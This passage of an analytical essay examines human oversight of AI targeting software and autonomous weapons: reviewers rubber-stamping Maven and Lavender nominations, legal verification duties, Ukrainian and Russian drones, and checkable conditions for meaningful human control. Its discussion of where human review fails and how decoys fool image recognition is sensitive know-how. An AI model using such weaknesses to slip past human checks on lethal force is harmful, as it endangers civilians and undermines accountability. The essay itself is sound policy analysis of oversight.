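He could see little of the machine's reasoning, and without that or a separate source, he would probably have accepted a false nomination as readily as a correct one. His story is often told as proof that human review has become a formality, and this is stronger evidence for that claim than the fact that he accepted nearly all the nominations. A very careful reviewer would have done the same if nearly all of them were correct.

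Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." Admiral Cooper of Central Command has said that people will always make the final decision on what to shoot and when, and that AI tools have cut some processes from hours or days to seconds.

These statements may well be true, and they are consistent with the targeter's account, since he did make each decision. A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for the lawful use of any AI tool. That establishes who is accountable for a mistake, but not whether the operator had a realistic chance of catching it. Manson argues in Bateman and Manson that the public also needs to know how long people had to decide, and whether they would doubt the machine or themselves first.

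### The case for these tools

Supporters of targeting software compare it with earlier staff work, which was slow and had mistakes of its own. Probasco describes targeting without Maven as a manual process with many opportunities for error, from collecting the data to granting permission. Manson heard of five people who watched drone video all day and still missed a lot. Software can search video that nobody has time to watch, compare it with other sources, look for civilians as well as targets, and warn staff about a nearby hospital.

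One member of the Maven team has argued that the ten civilians killed in Kabul in 2021 would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the project's work on drone cameras. Maven played no part in that strike. Reliable software might have detected the child who was visible two minutes before the launch, and an alert could have led the staff to stop. It would have been less likely to correct their misreading of the driver's errands, because it would have needed information about who he was.

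The argument for faster correction is strongest when someone in the military already knows that a target is wrong. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because a map mislabelled the building. Another map was up to date, and someone worried about the target telephoned but could not reach the right person in time. Manson told The Verge that connected systems could make it much easier to raise such a doubt, but could also turn a wrong entry into a strike more quickly. The outcome depends on whether the system shows the disagreement to the person deciding and whether that person can stop the attack.

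Another team member told Manson that software would have prevented a friendly-fire attack in 2011, and that "the machine can't be worse than a human". Tests that scored Maven at 60% and human analysts at 84% showed that it can be. But those tests used older models, and a program can help without beating an analyst at everything if it catches some of the mistakes the analyst would miss.

Supporters also say that Maven makes decisions easier to audit, because it tags each piece of data and lets headquarters follow events at the front. This would be a large improvement on telephone calls and loose spreadsheets. The public has seen little benefit from it so far, and Central Command could not say whether Maven had supported the strike that killed al-Rawi. The records may exist but be secret, or the investigators may not have known where to look.

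In reply to Shabibi's analysis, Palantir said its technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", according to Bot Mutiny. Even if the technology makes each strike safer for civilians, more civilians could die overall because, as Kraus notes, efficient targeting may lead commanders to order more attacks. If software halves the share of strikes that hit the wrong target but commanders order three times as many strikes, the number of mistaken strikes rises by 50%.

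### The missing measurements

The United States and Israel have not published how often their reviewers reject targets nominated by software, or how often those rejections are correct. The second figure is more important, because reviewers who guess could reject targets at the same rate as reviewers who check carefully.

The rejection rate should be easy to obtain. A system that passes each target from one person to the next can record who accepted it, when, and what else they opened before deciding. Checking whether the reviewers were right takes more work, because a separate team would have to randomly sample nominations, including rejected ones, and establish what each object was from later images or other evidence. A force that did this regularly could calculate its own staff's true-accept and false-accept rates separately for launchers, buildings and people.

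Manson told Hendrix that the military would also need to disclose how long it spends on each decision and how many sources it uses to corroborate each target. Researchers would need to know which strikes used AI to compare strikes with and without it in the same months and under the same rules. This comparison would answer the question about Somalia far better than comparing two periods.

American forces have carried out at least 207 strikes in Somalia since January 2025, compared with 48 under President Biden, according to Long War Journal's *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (2026). But US Africa Command no longer gives complete information about the strikes, and some of its announcements omit the location and any assessment of casualties.

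The military has good reason to keep some of this secret, because an enemy who knew which decoys fooled the software would build more of them. But an overall rejection rate published a year later would be of little use to an enemy, and the military could give the detailed figures to legislators or an inspector general in confidence.

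## Weapons that select their targets after launch

The officers who reviewed nominations from Lavender and Maven may have looked at them only briefly, but each nomination concerned a particular person or object. A commander who uses a weapon that selects its target after launch has no particular target to review. Suppose the commander sends the weapon into a valley to search for rocket launchers for two hours. The commander can find out beforehand what traffic normally uses the valley road and how often the weapon mistook lorries for launchers in tests, but not which vehicle it will hit or who will be standing beside it.

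Confirmation then becomes a forecast of what the weapon will strike, and it depends heavily on what else is in the area. Once most of the launchers were gone, a much larger share of the same weapon's strikes would be mistaken, as in the earlier arithmetic. Permission that was reasonable on the first day of a campaign could therefore be reckless a week later.

### Four ways to confirm a target

Designers can give a person four different kinds of control over such an attack:

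| What the person approves | What the person can know | What the person can stop | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A particular target, before launch | That target, as it was when someone last observed it | The launch, and later the attack if the weapon has a link | The weapon continues to that target |
| The weapon's choice, by data link | The object the weapon has found, as its camera shows it | Each attack, by doing nothing | No attack |
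| The weapon's choice, unless the person vetoes it in time | The same, for as long as the countdown lasts | Each attack, by acting in time | The attack goes ahead |
| A category, an area and a period | The kind of object, and what is usually in the area | The mission, before launch | The attack goes ahead |

The first design suits targets such as a bridge, which won't move while staff spend weeks on the file. For a launcher, approval by link gives the reviewer a more recent picture, perhaps only seconds old. The timed veto uses the same picture, but an officer supervising six weapons may have to judge two matches at once, and the weapons will attack any vehicle the officer doesn't review in time. By the usual definition, only the last two designs are autonomous weapons, because in the first two a person decides on each target.

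The fourth design resembles a kill box, except that no aircrew is there to identify each vehicle.

### The Harpy and a weapon that recognizes vehicles

Sari uses two weapons to show how much of verification moves from people to the machine. The first is the Harpy, an Israeli munition that finds radars by their signals. It can search for up to two and a half hours, according to one account Sari cites, and it breaks off an attack if the radar stops transmitting before impact.

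The second model is based on the SPICE-250, the guided bomb that recognizes targets by camera. Sari supposes that a force sends a similar weapon to search an area for both mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns, without knowing where any of them are. The weapon would classify each vehicle it detected, rank those that qualified, pick one and track it until impact. The real bomb is usually less autonomous. A pilot selects a type of target and assigns a particular target to each bomb, and in 2019 the manufacturer mentioned automatic selection of a second target only as a possible upgrade.

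The four parts of verification divide as follows:

| Part of the duty | Harpy | Weapon modelled on the SPICE-250 |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Staff supply the signal library; the weapon detects emissions | Staff supply the target profiles; the weapon searches by camera |
| Judging reliability | Staff set the required match; the weapon applies it to a signal | Staff set the required match; the weapon applies it to learned visual features |
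| Legal characterization | Staff, before launch | Staff, before launch, unless the software changes its own profiles |
| Individuation | The weapon, just before it dives | The weapon, which must then keep track of the same vehicle |

Sari regards the Harpy's share as modest because it recognizes a target by the feature that makes it a target. Little else emits the signal of an air-defence radar. A rack of tubes is much weaker evidence of a launcher, since a lorry carrying drainpipes has one too. A program that has learned to look for tubes is using them as a stand-in for the legal category. If the software could also adjust its own profiles or thresholds, Sari says, the line between applying a legal decision and making a new one would blur.

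One weakness of the Harpy is that a radar signal carries no information about the radar's surroundings. A radar on the roof of a block of flats emits the same signal as one in a desert. An enemy could also set up a cheap transmitter that imitates a radar, which would waste a Harpy and endanger anyone living nearby.

Because the second weapon ranks targets, it also has to compare the danger to civilians from attacking each one. Article 57(3) of Additional Protocol I requires attackers who can choose between objectives offering a similar military advantage to pick the one they expect to attack with the least danger to civilians. A program that ranked vehicles only by how clearly they matched the target description might choose a launcher beside a clinic over one in an empty field.

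### The case for finishing the legal assessment before launch

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate this to a machine. Since nobody intervenes after activation, the user has to make the assessment beforehand. It must cover every strike the weapon might carry out while active, anywhere in the area, and allow for changes the user could reasonably foresee. In the ICRC's view, each strike is an attack that begins at activation, much as some landmine rules apply from the moment soldiers lay the mines.

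The strongest argument for this view is that it stops a commander from launching a weapon without knowing what might set it off. The ICRC says that using a weapon that hunts troop carriers where civilian vehicles could be expected to trigger it would be an indiscriminate attack. By the same reasoning, the commander in the valley couldn't send the launcher-hunting weapon down a road full of timber lorries, even if most of its strikes would hit launchers. The rule also leaves the decision to someone who can still refuse.

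The ICRC prefers targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, because a target's status can change after launch. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written for the United Nations talks on these weapons, contrasts them with a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use. The bus would match its target profile equally well at both times. A rocket launcher's status is far less likely to change during a two-hour search.

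A forecast about all possible targets is not a check of the actual one. Sari objects that the duty to verify concerns the particular object, which nobody has found yet when the weapon is activated. If people had to complete every part of verification themselves, no autonomous weapon could be lawful. Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti are among the scholars who accept that conclusion, but the ICRC does not.

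The ICRC's defenders could reply that a commander can sometimes check everything in an area. If the commander establishes that the only ships in a stretch of sea are enemy warships, then the commander has already assessed whichever ship the weapon hits. I think this reply works, but only while the commander's knowledge of the area stays accurate. It would no longer work if a fishing boat arrived an hour later.

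### The case for letting the machine do part of it

Sari concludes that verification is not complete until the weapon has identified a particular object, so the weapon performs part of the verification. He finds nothing in Article 57 that requires a person to perform every step. When there is doubt, the law presumes that an object normally in civilian use is civilian. In Sari's view, a weapon applies that presumption if it holds fire whenever the confidence level of a match is below a set threshold, provided a reasonable commander would accept the threshold.

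This is a better description of such an attack, because only the weapon is there to establish that the vehicle in the valley is a launcher, as something must. This description makes the weapon's error rate a legal matter as well as a technical one.

A program's confidence score reflects only the features it measures, so a launcher on display outside a museum could match perfectly. A person can doubt a match for reasons that nobody listed in advance, and can then ask for another look. The treaty also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify targets, and a weapon can't receive a nearby patrol's reports unless someone has given it a way to do so.

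The right level of confidence is also hard to choose. A weapon whose matches were right two times in three would seem to pass Norway's test, which requires that a target be more likely than not lawful. But a commander who launched 30 such weapons into the valley could expect about ten to hit the wrong vehicle. If a standard tolerates some uncertainty in each decision, a machine that applies it many times will make a roughly predictable number of mistakes.

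In Sari's view, the duty requires people to take part, other things being equal, if they could feasibly verify a target with more confidence than the machine could. He would let a machine perform all four parts only if it could meet the required standard and the military benefit outweighed the likely humanitarian harm.

Harm to bystanders is a problem for both sides, because nobody can estimate it without knowing where the strike will fall. The ICRC would confine these weapons to places without civilians. Sari sees three options after activation. People could estimate the harm from what the weapon transmits, which would slow the attack. The machine could estimate it, although he accepts that present systems lack the necessary judgement. Or the weapon could break off the attack whenever it detected civilians or civilian property nearby, which would make it much less useful, especially since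 there is nearly always some civilian property around.

The ICRC and Sari would reach much the same answer about a Harpy sent against radars in an empty desert. They would disagree about a target such as an ordinary lorry that soldiers have taken over. The ICRC would rule it out for these weapons because fleeing civilians may be driving similar lorries, while Sari would ask how well the machine could tell them apart. The ICRC's caution seems right here, because the lorries differ in who is using them and what for, and better recognition of lorries would not reveal that.

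### Drones that finish an attack in Ukraine

Most of the autonomy on the Ukrainian front falls outside this dispute, because a person picks the target first. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) distinguish this "last mile targeting" from weapons that are autonomous throughout an engagement, and argue that criticisms of one kind of system often don't apply to another. The ICRC also excludes weapons that only lock on to a target someone has already chosen.

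Jamming is the main reason for letting software steer a drone to its target. The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN (2026), summarizing a Business Insider report, describes a function called target lock. The operator marks a target on the drone's video, and the software then steers towards it even if the picture and the control signal disappear. Links can also fail without enemy interference. The Hornet, a medium-range drone, communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal, and a steep dive can turn the antenna away from the satellite just before impact.

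In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot known as Mex described an attack on what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away. "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it," he said.

The technology has spread quickly. The military news site Trench Art dates its large-scale use on short-range quadcopters to 2025 and on longer-range fixed-wing drones to 2026. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS, describes Ukrainian firms developing the software separately from the aircraft so that units can add it to many kinds of drone. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer in Ukraine's National Guard used the term "task-level autonomy" for software that tracks, navigates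 and locks on but does not run the whole attack.

Target lock leaves most of the verification to the operator, who can see the vehicle and compare it with other information before marking it. The machine then has to keep tracking that vehicle. If the link fails two kilometres from the target and the drone flies at 100 kilometres an hour, the operator has no control for the last 72 seconds, and a child might walk up to the vehicle in that time. This is a real disadvantage compared with a drone under full control, but an artillery crew can't recall a shell either, and a shell doesn't follow a moving target.

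A vehicle that disappears behind trees is a harder case. If the software searches for it and locks on to a vehicle that comes out the other side, it has identified the target again without anyone checking. Norway's manual requires attackers who lose sight of a person to identify that person again, and the same reasoning applies to a vehicle. A drone with automatic reacquisition can therefore go from tracking a target that a person chose to selecting one itself, even if its maker still calls it by the same name.

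Some Ukrainian systems are openly moving towards selecting targets after launch. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, an expert says an operator guides a drone to the target area. The drone then searches for the target and identifies it independently if contact is lost. The expert warns that after a 200-kilometre flight on its own, an error could endanger civilians or friendly troops. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) reports the defence ministry's account of long-range drones that switch from manual to autonomous control for the final approach, then analyse live video to identify military equipment. This could be last-stage guidance or selection by machine, depending on whether someone has already chosen the specific target.

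Russia has similar weapons. A study by the Molfar Intelligence Institute and the Ukrainian outlet AIN (2026) describes drones and missiles that lock on automatically and keep guiding themselves after losing contact with their operators. It also cites Ukrainian intelligence reports of newer weapons that can search for and select their own targets.

### Reported cases of selection without an operator

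On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, calls the drone fully autonomous. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the newspaper that these were the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting.

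The evidence comes from Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the team that examined the wreckage. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that investigators found no remote-control antennas on the drone. Its computer held unencrypted data, including images of the terrain and code listing the kinds of object it was trained to attack. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which emitted radio signals. Ukraine has an interest in publicizing such an attack, but the physical evidence is specific and much stronger than a claim about what a weapon can do.

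People chose to attack a petrol station in a city and sent the drone there, and software trained to recognize propane tanks chose an object within it. The city's air-defence commander's statement that "Machines are making decisions to strike" is therefore only partly true of this attack. The three people died because the drone failed to clear a block of flats on the way and hit a wall, not because the software misidentified an object. A petrol station can be a military objective if it supplies an army, but a program that recognizes propane tanks can't establish whether it does.

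Ukraine has also used such weapons. Tom's Hardware reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as defence minister, described tests of a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. The site also reports that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. Soldiers are among the hardest targets for a machine to assess. The ICRC points out that, to a sensor, a man putting down his rifle to surrender may look much like a man about to raise it.

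An older case, from Libya in March 2020, is much less certain. A UN panel reported that forces there had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones against retreating fighters, and credited the drones with a "fire, forget and find" capability. Sari notes that even if the report is right, it doesn't establish that the drones carried out the whole process of developing and validating a target.

On 25 August 2026, the day after the New York Times published its report, the UN and the ICRC repeated their call for international rules. ICTJ's *UN and Red Cross Step Up Call for International Rules* (2026) says the two organizations had not confirmed the use of autonomous weapons on the battlefield. That statement probably refers to newer kinds, because the ICRC's paper lists mines, some circling munitions and close-in guns as autonomous weapons already in use.

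### Tests, decoys and changed conditions

In September 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry announced the results of trials of terminal-guidance modules against moving ground targets. According to the news site Holovne v Ukraini (2026), seven companies took part, and the products of six passed and were recommended for purchase. This is good evidence that the modules can hit a moving vehicle, but it doesn't establish their false-alarm rate. Measuring that would require a trial with lorries among the targets and a count of how often a module locked on to one.

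Such a rate would also need regular updating, as the Americans found when Maven's desert-trained models failed to recognize tanks in snow. An enemy also has good reason to cause such changes deliberately. In Zaporizhzhia, people have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. The ICRC argues that autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime because an opponent will try to hack, deceive or obstruct them.

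When a weapon has been deceived, its instructions determine what it does next. A drone that can't recognize the tank it was sent to hit might crash harmlessly or turn back. If its instructions allow it to attack the next best match, hiding the tank could cause it to attack something else. A test of the drone's accuracy against an assigned target would not cover that possibility.

### Why air defence is an imperfect precedent

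Supporters of autonomous weapons can reasonably point out that navies have relied on the Phalanx gun for more than four decades. The ICRC accepts that such systems show how forces can limit autonomy, because most operate where there are no civilians and almost all have an operator who can cancel an attack.

The precedent of guns that defend ships supports less than it seems to, because those guns have a much easier job than a weapon searching a valley. An object diving towards a warship at several hundred metres a second has no common civilian equivalent. Its speed and direction are also direct evidence of an attack, so recognizing it nearly settles whether the crew may shoot it down. Speed and direction provide no such evidence for a parked launcher or a lorry beside it.

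How long a weapon operates also matters. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers five kilometres in about 17 seconds, which is too little time for a person to investigate, but also for a school bus to arrive. The crew can switch the gun on when they expect an attack and off when a friendly helicopter approaches. When a weapon searches for two hours far from its operator, much more can change around it.

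Even air defence goes wrong when conditions no longer match those it was designed for, as in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. Air defence is therefore most useful as a precedent where the conditions are the same. Interceptor drones work in similar conditions, because the drones they target are in the air and rarely have anyone aboard, although falling wreckage can still endanger people on the ground.

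### Whether a final check by radio defeats the purpose

A common objection to approval by data link is that requiring a human to approve the target removes the advantage of an autonomous weapon. Whether it does depends on the purpose of the autonomy.

When the target is an incoming missile, a person can't review it in the time available. The same is largely true for a drone's target in the last seconds of its dive, when jamming has already cut the link. But the drone's operator can approve the target earlier, while the picture is still good, which is how target lock works.

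The objection is mostly wrong if the purpose is to find launchers in a large area, because the weapon still does the searching, which takes most of the time, and a person looks only at what it finds. The weapon also still saves labour, since someone who would otherwise spend half an hour flying one drone could review 15 matches in that time, at two minutes each. The objection is stronger when it concerns secrecy, because a drone that transmits pictures can reveal its position, while the group over Zaporizhzhia flew in radio silence. A short transmission when the weapon finds a match would reduce that risk but not remove it.

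The cost of a check also depends on what the weapon does when the link fails. Suppose that weapons using the hypothetical program from the earlier arithmetic find 90 launchers and 45 other vehicles. The link works for two-thirds of each, and the reviewer accepts 90% of the launchers and 20% of the other vehicles, as before:

| Rule | Launchers attacked | Other vehicles attacked | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
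| No check after launch | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| Timed veto: attack if the link fails | 84 | 21 | 80% |
| Approval required: no attack if the link fails | 54 | 6 | 90% |

Compared with the veto, requiring approval spares 15 other vehicles but lets 30 more launchers escape. A commander who considers a mistaken strike more than twice as bad as a missed launcher should therefore require approval. Fewer launchers would escape if a weapon without a link could circle and try again, and more would escape if the enemy could jam the whole valley.

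These figures assume that the reviewer has separate evidence. A reviewer who sees only the image that the weapon misclassified might accept 60% of the false matches, which would leave 18 other vehicles on the list instead of 6.

Sari and the ICRC are closer on this point than their legal theories suggest. Sari's version of the duty requires people to take part where they can feasibly do better than the machine. The ICRC says that choosing an autonomous weapon doesn't excuse an attacker from precautions that another available weapon would have allowed, so a commander may have to use a weapon with a working link to its operator if one is available. The ICRC also wants users to be able to monitor autonomous weapons and deactivate them in time, and wants weapons that don't allow this to destroy or disable themselves. The Harpy already breaks off its attack when the radar it is targeting stops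 transmitting, and a designer could make a weapon do the same when it loses contact with its operator.

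## Standards for meaningful human control and how they fare against the evidence

Sari and the ICRC both want people to keep some control over a weapon after launch where feasible. The longer argument over how much control is enough mostly concerns the phrase "meaningful human control".

### Four accounts of control

Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty rule on reviewing new weapons, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. The group wanted such control over individual attacks, and *Structuring Debate on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2013) sets out three requirements for it. The people responsible for an attack need adequate information about the area, the weapon's effects and the reasons for proposing a particular object as a target. An operator must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry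 out the attack must be accountable for the result.

The Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's names took a positive action every time and was in principle accountable, but seems to have lacked information. Article 36 was right to ask for it, but its term "adequate" is so vague that two governments could accept the whole proposal and still disagree about whether this officer was in control.

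In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven adapted a theory of free will and moral responsibility into a more exact definition. Under their "tracking" condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under their "tracing" condition, its actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands what it can do and recognizes that others may rightly hold them responsible for the system.

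Neither condition requires a person to approve each strike. A weapon that broke off its attack whenever a child came near the launcher might track a commander's reasons better than a tired officer approving labels. The theory has the advantage of not treating a signature as control. But tracking is hard to verify from a design, because only realistic tests can show how often a program mistakes a lorry for a rack of tubes.

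Tracing is easier to check, and it requires more than the official assurance that a commander is always responsible. The artillery targeter who kept clicking "accept" in Maven was responsible for each decision, but he had little idea why the software had flagged what it did.

Ekelhof argues in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that the debate focuses too much on one operator and one weapon at the moment of attack. Armed forces spread control across the whole targeting process. A pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb through cloud relies on analysts, lawyers and planners for almost everything that makes the target lawful, yet few people would say the bomb lacks human control.

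This accurately describes NATO's targeting cycle, but it is too easy to meet as a standard, because the Minab school also passed through a multi-stage review. Spreading control out gives more people the chance to notice a mistake, but it also lets each of them assume that someone else has checked. A better standard would require a force to name, for each part of verification, who did it and what evidence they used.

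In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) want to replace control with command. Citing Ekelhof and Eklund, they list four elements found in earlier definitions: trained and well-informed operators, the means and time to intervene, a predictable and well-tested system, and accountability throughout the system's life. They object that direct control gives up the speed that makes the machine worth having and depends on radio links that an enemy will try to jam. They would have the commander state a mission's purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and let the machine decide how to carry it out. Western armies already treat junior officers this way, under a philosophy called mission command.

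Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the idea with an invented story about an uncrewed vehicle that evacuates a wounded soldier. The commander tells it to report back with a recommendation if leaving the planned route would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle's message doesn't get through, and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour when the vehicle is partway through it.

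That is sensible for an ambulance, because waiting could kill the patient. A weapon that followed the same rule would have the most freedom to attack when nobody could stop it. Hepworth and colleagues also accept that mutual trust, one of the principles of mission command, doesn't apply to machines. They would rely on training, testing and certification to give the commander confidence, so their proposal depends especially on good evidence about how often the machine is wrong.

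### American policy

The main American rule on these weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012. The Federation of American Scientists quoted its aim as reducing failures "that could lead to unintended engagements". The Pentagon reissued it in January 2023, but *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reported that its core was unchanged. Weapons must go through reviews to ensure that their design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

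Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the risks, and Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that its key phrase has lacked a clear definition. Some flexibility may be justified, since a ship's gun firing at missiles and a weapon searching a valley need different kinds of supervision, but someone then has to write down what "appropriate" means for each. The Senate's draft defence bill would make the Pentagon do this by sorting systems into two risk tiers, each with its own required level of human judgment, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026).

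The directive covers weapons, so it does little to govern software that only nominates targets. The House version of the bill would have the Pentagon extend the directive to systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force.

American targeting doctrine may be moving the other way. Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that the Pentagon had revised the doctrine in April without announcing it. A new chapter on the future of targeting envisions a move from today's "human in the loop", who initiates actions, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

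The chapter is a forecast and doesn't authorize any weapon. The same document warns against over-reliance on AI and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

Even so, the change the chapter describes would be large. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) liken a required approval to a gate, and a chance to veto to a switch. In the earlier example of weapons with an unreliable data link, those that attacked unless someone vetoed the strike hit 21 vehicles that weren't launchers, while those that needed approval hit six.

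On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum giving the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requiring it to review the directive every year after that, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. The deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version. An expert quoted in Small Wars Journal (2026) had warned that the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise such directives without asking Congress.

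A law would be harder to change. Besides the risk tiers, the Senate's draft would require ways for people to supervise and stop a system, and records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported in mid-November that the two houses still had to negotiate and pass a final bill.

### The UN talks

The UN's group of government experts on autonomous weapons has stopped using "meaningful human control". Hepworth and colleagues note that by 2025 its term was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The new wording combines "judgment", the word used in the American directive, with "control", the word campaigners want, which may help governments with opposing views to sign the same text.

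In November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing rules. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to write them and that governments have not decided whether the rules will be legally binding. "Context-appropriate" will have the same weakness as "appropriate" unless the experts specify which contexts call for which checks.

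### Six conditions that an inspector could check

Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-supported decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Just Security finds that most of the Senate bills protect a person's authority to decide but do not specify how much time, information and independence that person needs.

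An inspector visiting a targeting cell couldn't measure whether control was "meaningful", but could check six narrower things. Some of them come from existing proposals, and others are inferences from the evidence on errors:

| Condition | What an inspector could check | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Independent information | Whether the reviewer used a recent source that the nomination did not rely on | A House bill asks for a non-AI source; "recent" and "independent" are inferences |
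| Enough time | Minutes available for each nomination, against how long the checks take | Earlier definitions of control require enough time; the comparison is an inference |
| Power to refuse without penalty | Whether a refusal stops the attack, and whether refusing is harder than approving | Earlier definitions and the Senate draft cover the power to intervene; "without penalty" is an inference |
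| Known system error rates | Hit and false-alarm rates for this kind of target in this terrain and season | Senate bills require testing; local rates are an inference |
| A measured rate of catching false nominations | The share of planted false nominations that reviewers reject | Inference from the odds rule |
| Records for later review | What the reviewer saw, how long the review took, the decision and what the target turned out to be | The Senate draft requires records of how systems select targets; the reviewer's part is an inference |

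The House bill described in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) would make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for the bill's first five years. This is close to the right test, but a second source is useful only if it could contradict the nomination, whether or not it involves AI. The staff who approved the Minab strike might have met the bill's requirement, since the outdated record of the school seems to have been an ordinary intelligence record. Software that compared the record with a recent image might have caught the mistake. Several experts suggested to Bloomberg a similar automatic check against public sites such as Google Maps, which would flag anomalies for a person to examine.

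Baum and Laux observe that two people with the same power over a decision can differ in whether they form their judgment independently of the machine or through it. An officer whose approval is required for every strike, but who knows only what the program displays, will approve nearly all of them.

Paperwork can also weaken the power to refuse. A memo that Defense Secretary Hegseth signed in September 2026 to speed up approvals of counter-drone equipment requires a signed explanation for every rejected request, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo doesn't cover strikes, and for equipment the rule may be a good way to reduce needless delay. A similar rule in a targeting cell would make refusing a nomination more work than approving it, which could lead people to approve doubtful nominations late in a shift. The cell could avoid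 this by asking for the same short note for approvals and refusals.

The Senate draft calls for training people to question and override a system's output. The training will do little good if commanders judge a cell by how many targets it approves. The US Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour is better in this one respect, because it also counts decisions to dismiss a target.

A bill from Senator Elissa Slotkin deals with error rates most directly. It would let the defense secretary waive a ban on autonomous lethal force in extraordinary circumstances, but only for systems whose error rate is no higher than that of trained human operators doing similar work. To apply that test, the Pentagon would have to measure the error rates of both its operators and its systems.

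The Pentagon may not be ready to monitor its AI systems once they are in use. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the GAO surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, and three of them didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system in use. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. But an error rate from testing soon goes out of date if nobody checks it in the field.

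### A single artillery mission

The observer on the ridge who reports a rocket launcher under the trees can see the vehicle, keep watching it while the guns prepare, and call off the mission by radio. The observer therefore has first-hand information and meets the conditions on time and refusal.

The fire-support cell can also stop the mission, but it can't see the vehicle, so only the observer has confirmed what the target is. A drone operator could provide a second confirmation, as long as they looked at the vehicle before hearing the observer's description.

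A traditional artillery mission does worse on measurement. An army is unlikely to know how often its observers mistake lorries for launchers or how often anyone catches the mistake, and the mission record may contain little more than a position and a short description. Such a mission can therefore fail about half of the conditions for meaningful human control, and a supporter of targeting software could fairly complain of a double standard.

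Scale justifies some of the difference, because an observer who can't tell the two vehicles apart makes the mistake in one place, while a program with the same fault makes it everywhere the force uses the program. The complaint is still a good reason to measure observers' accuracy.

### A day of 1,000 software nominations

Suppose a cell of 20 people receives 1,000 nominations during a 12-hour shift. If they did nothing but review, they would have a little over 14 minutes for each. That is long enough to compare a building with a recent satellite image, but often too short to send a drone to look at a vehicle. The cell could meet the time condition for buildings and fail it for vehicles on the same day, so an inspector should ask for review times by type of target rather than an average.

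At this volume, the number of vehicles wrongly approved as targets depends on how often reviewers catch false nominations. If two-thirds of the nominations are correct, as in the earlier arithmetic, the list contains about 667 launchers and 333 other vehicles. Reviewers would approve about 67 of those other vehicles if they accepted 20% of false nominations, and about 300 if they accepted 90%. A commander who has never measured the reviewers' error rate can't know which result to expect.

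A cell could measure its false-accept rate by planting 50 nominations that should be rejected in its list, which would add about 12 hours of reviewing, or one person's shift. If the cell approved 10 of the 50, the rate would be about 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 34%. After four such days, 40 approvals out of 200 would narrow the interval to about 15% to 26%, which is precise enough to tell careful reviewers from people who approve almost everything. The test would also show whether the rate rose during the shift.

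### A loitering weapon with a category

A commander who sends a weapon into a valley to search for launchers has time to study the valley and can refuse to launch. But once the weapon is searching without a communications link, nobody has independent information about the vehicle it finds or can refuse the attack. In the odds rule, this is the same as a reviewer who accepts everything.

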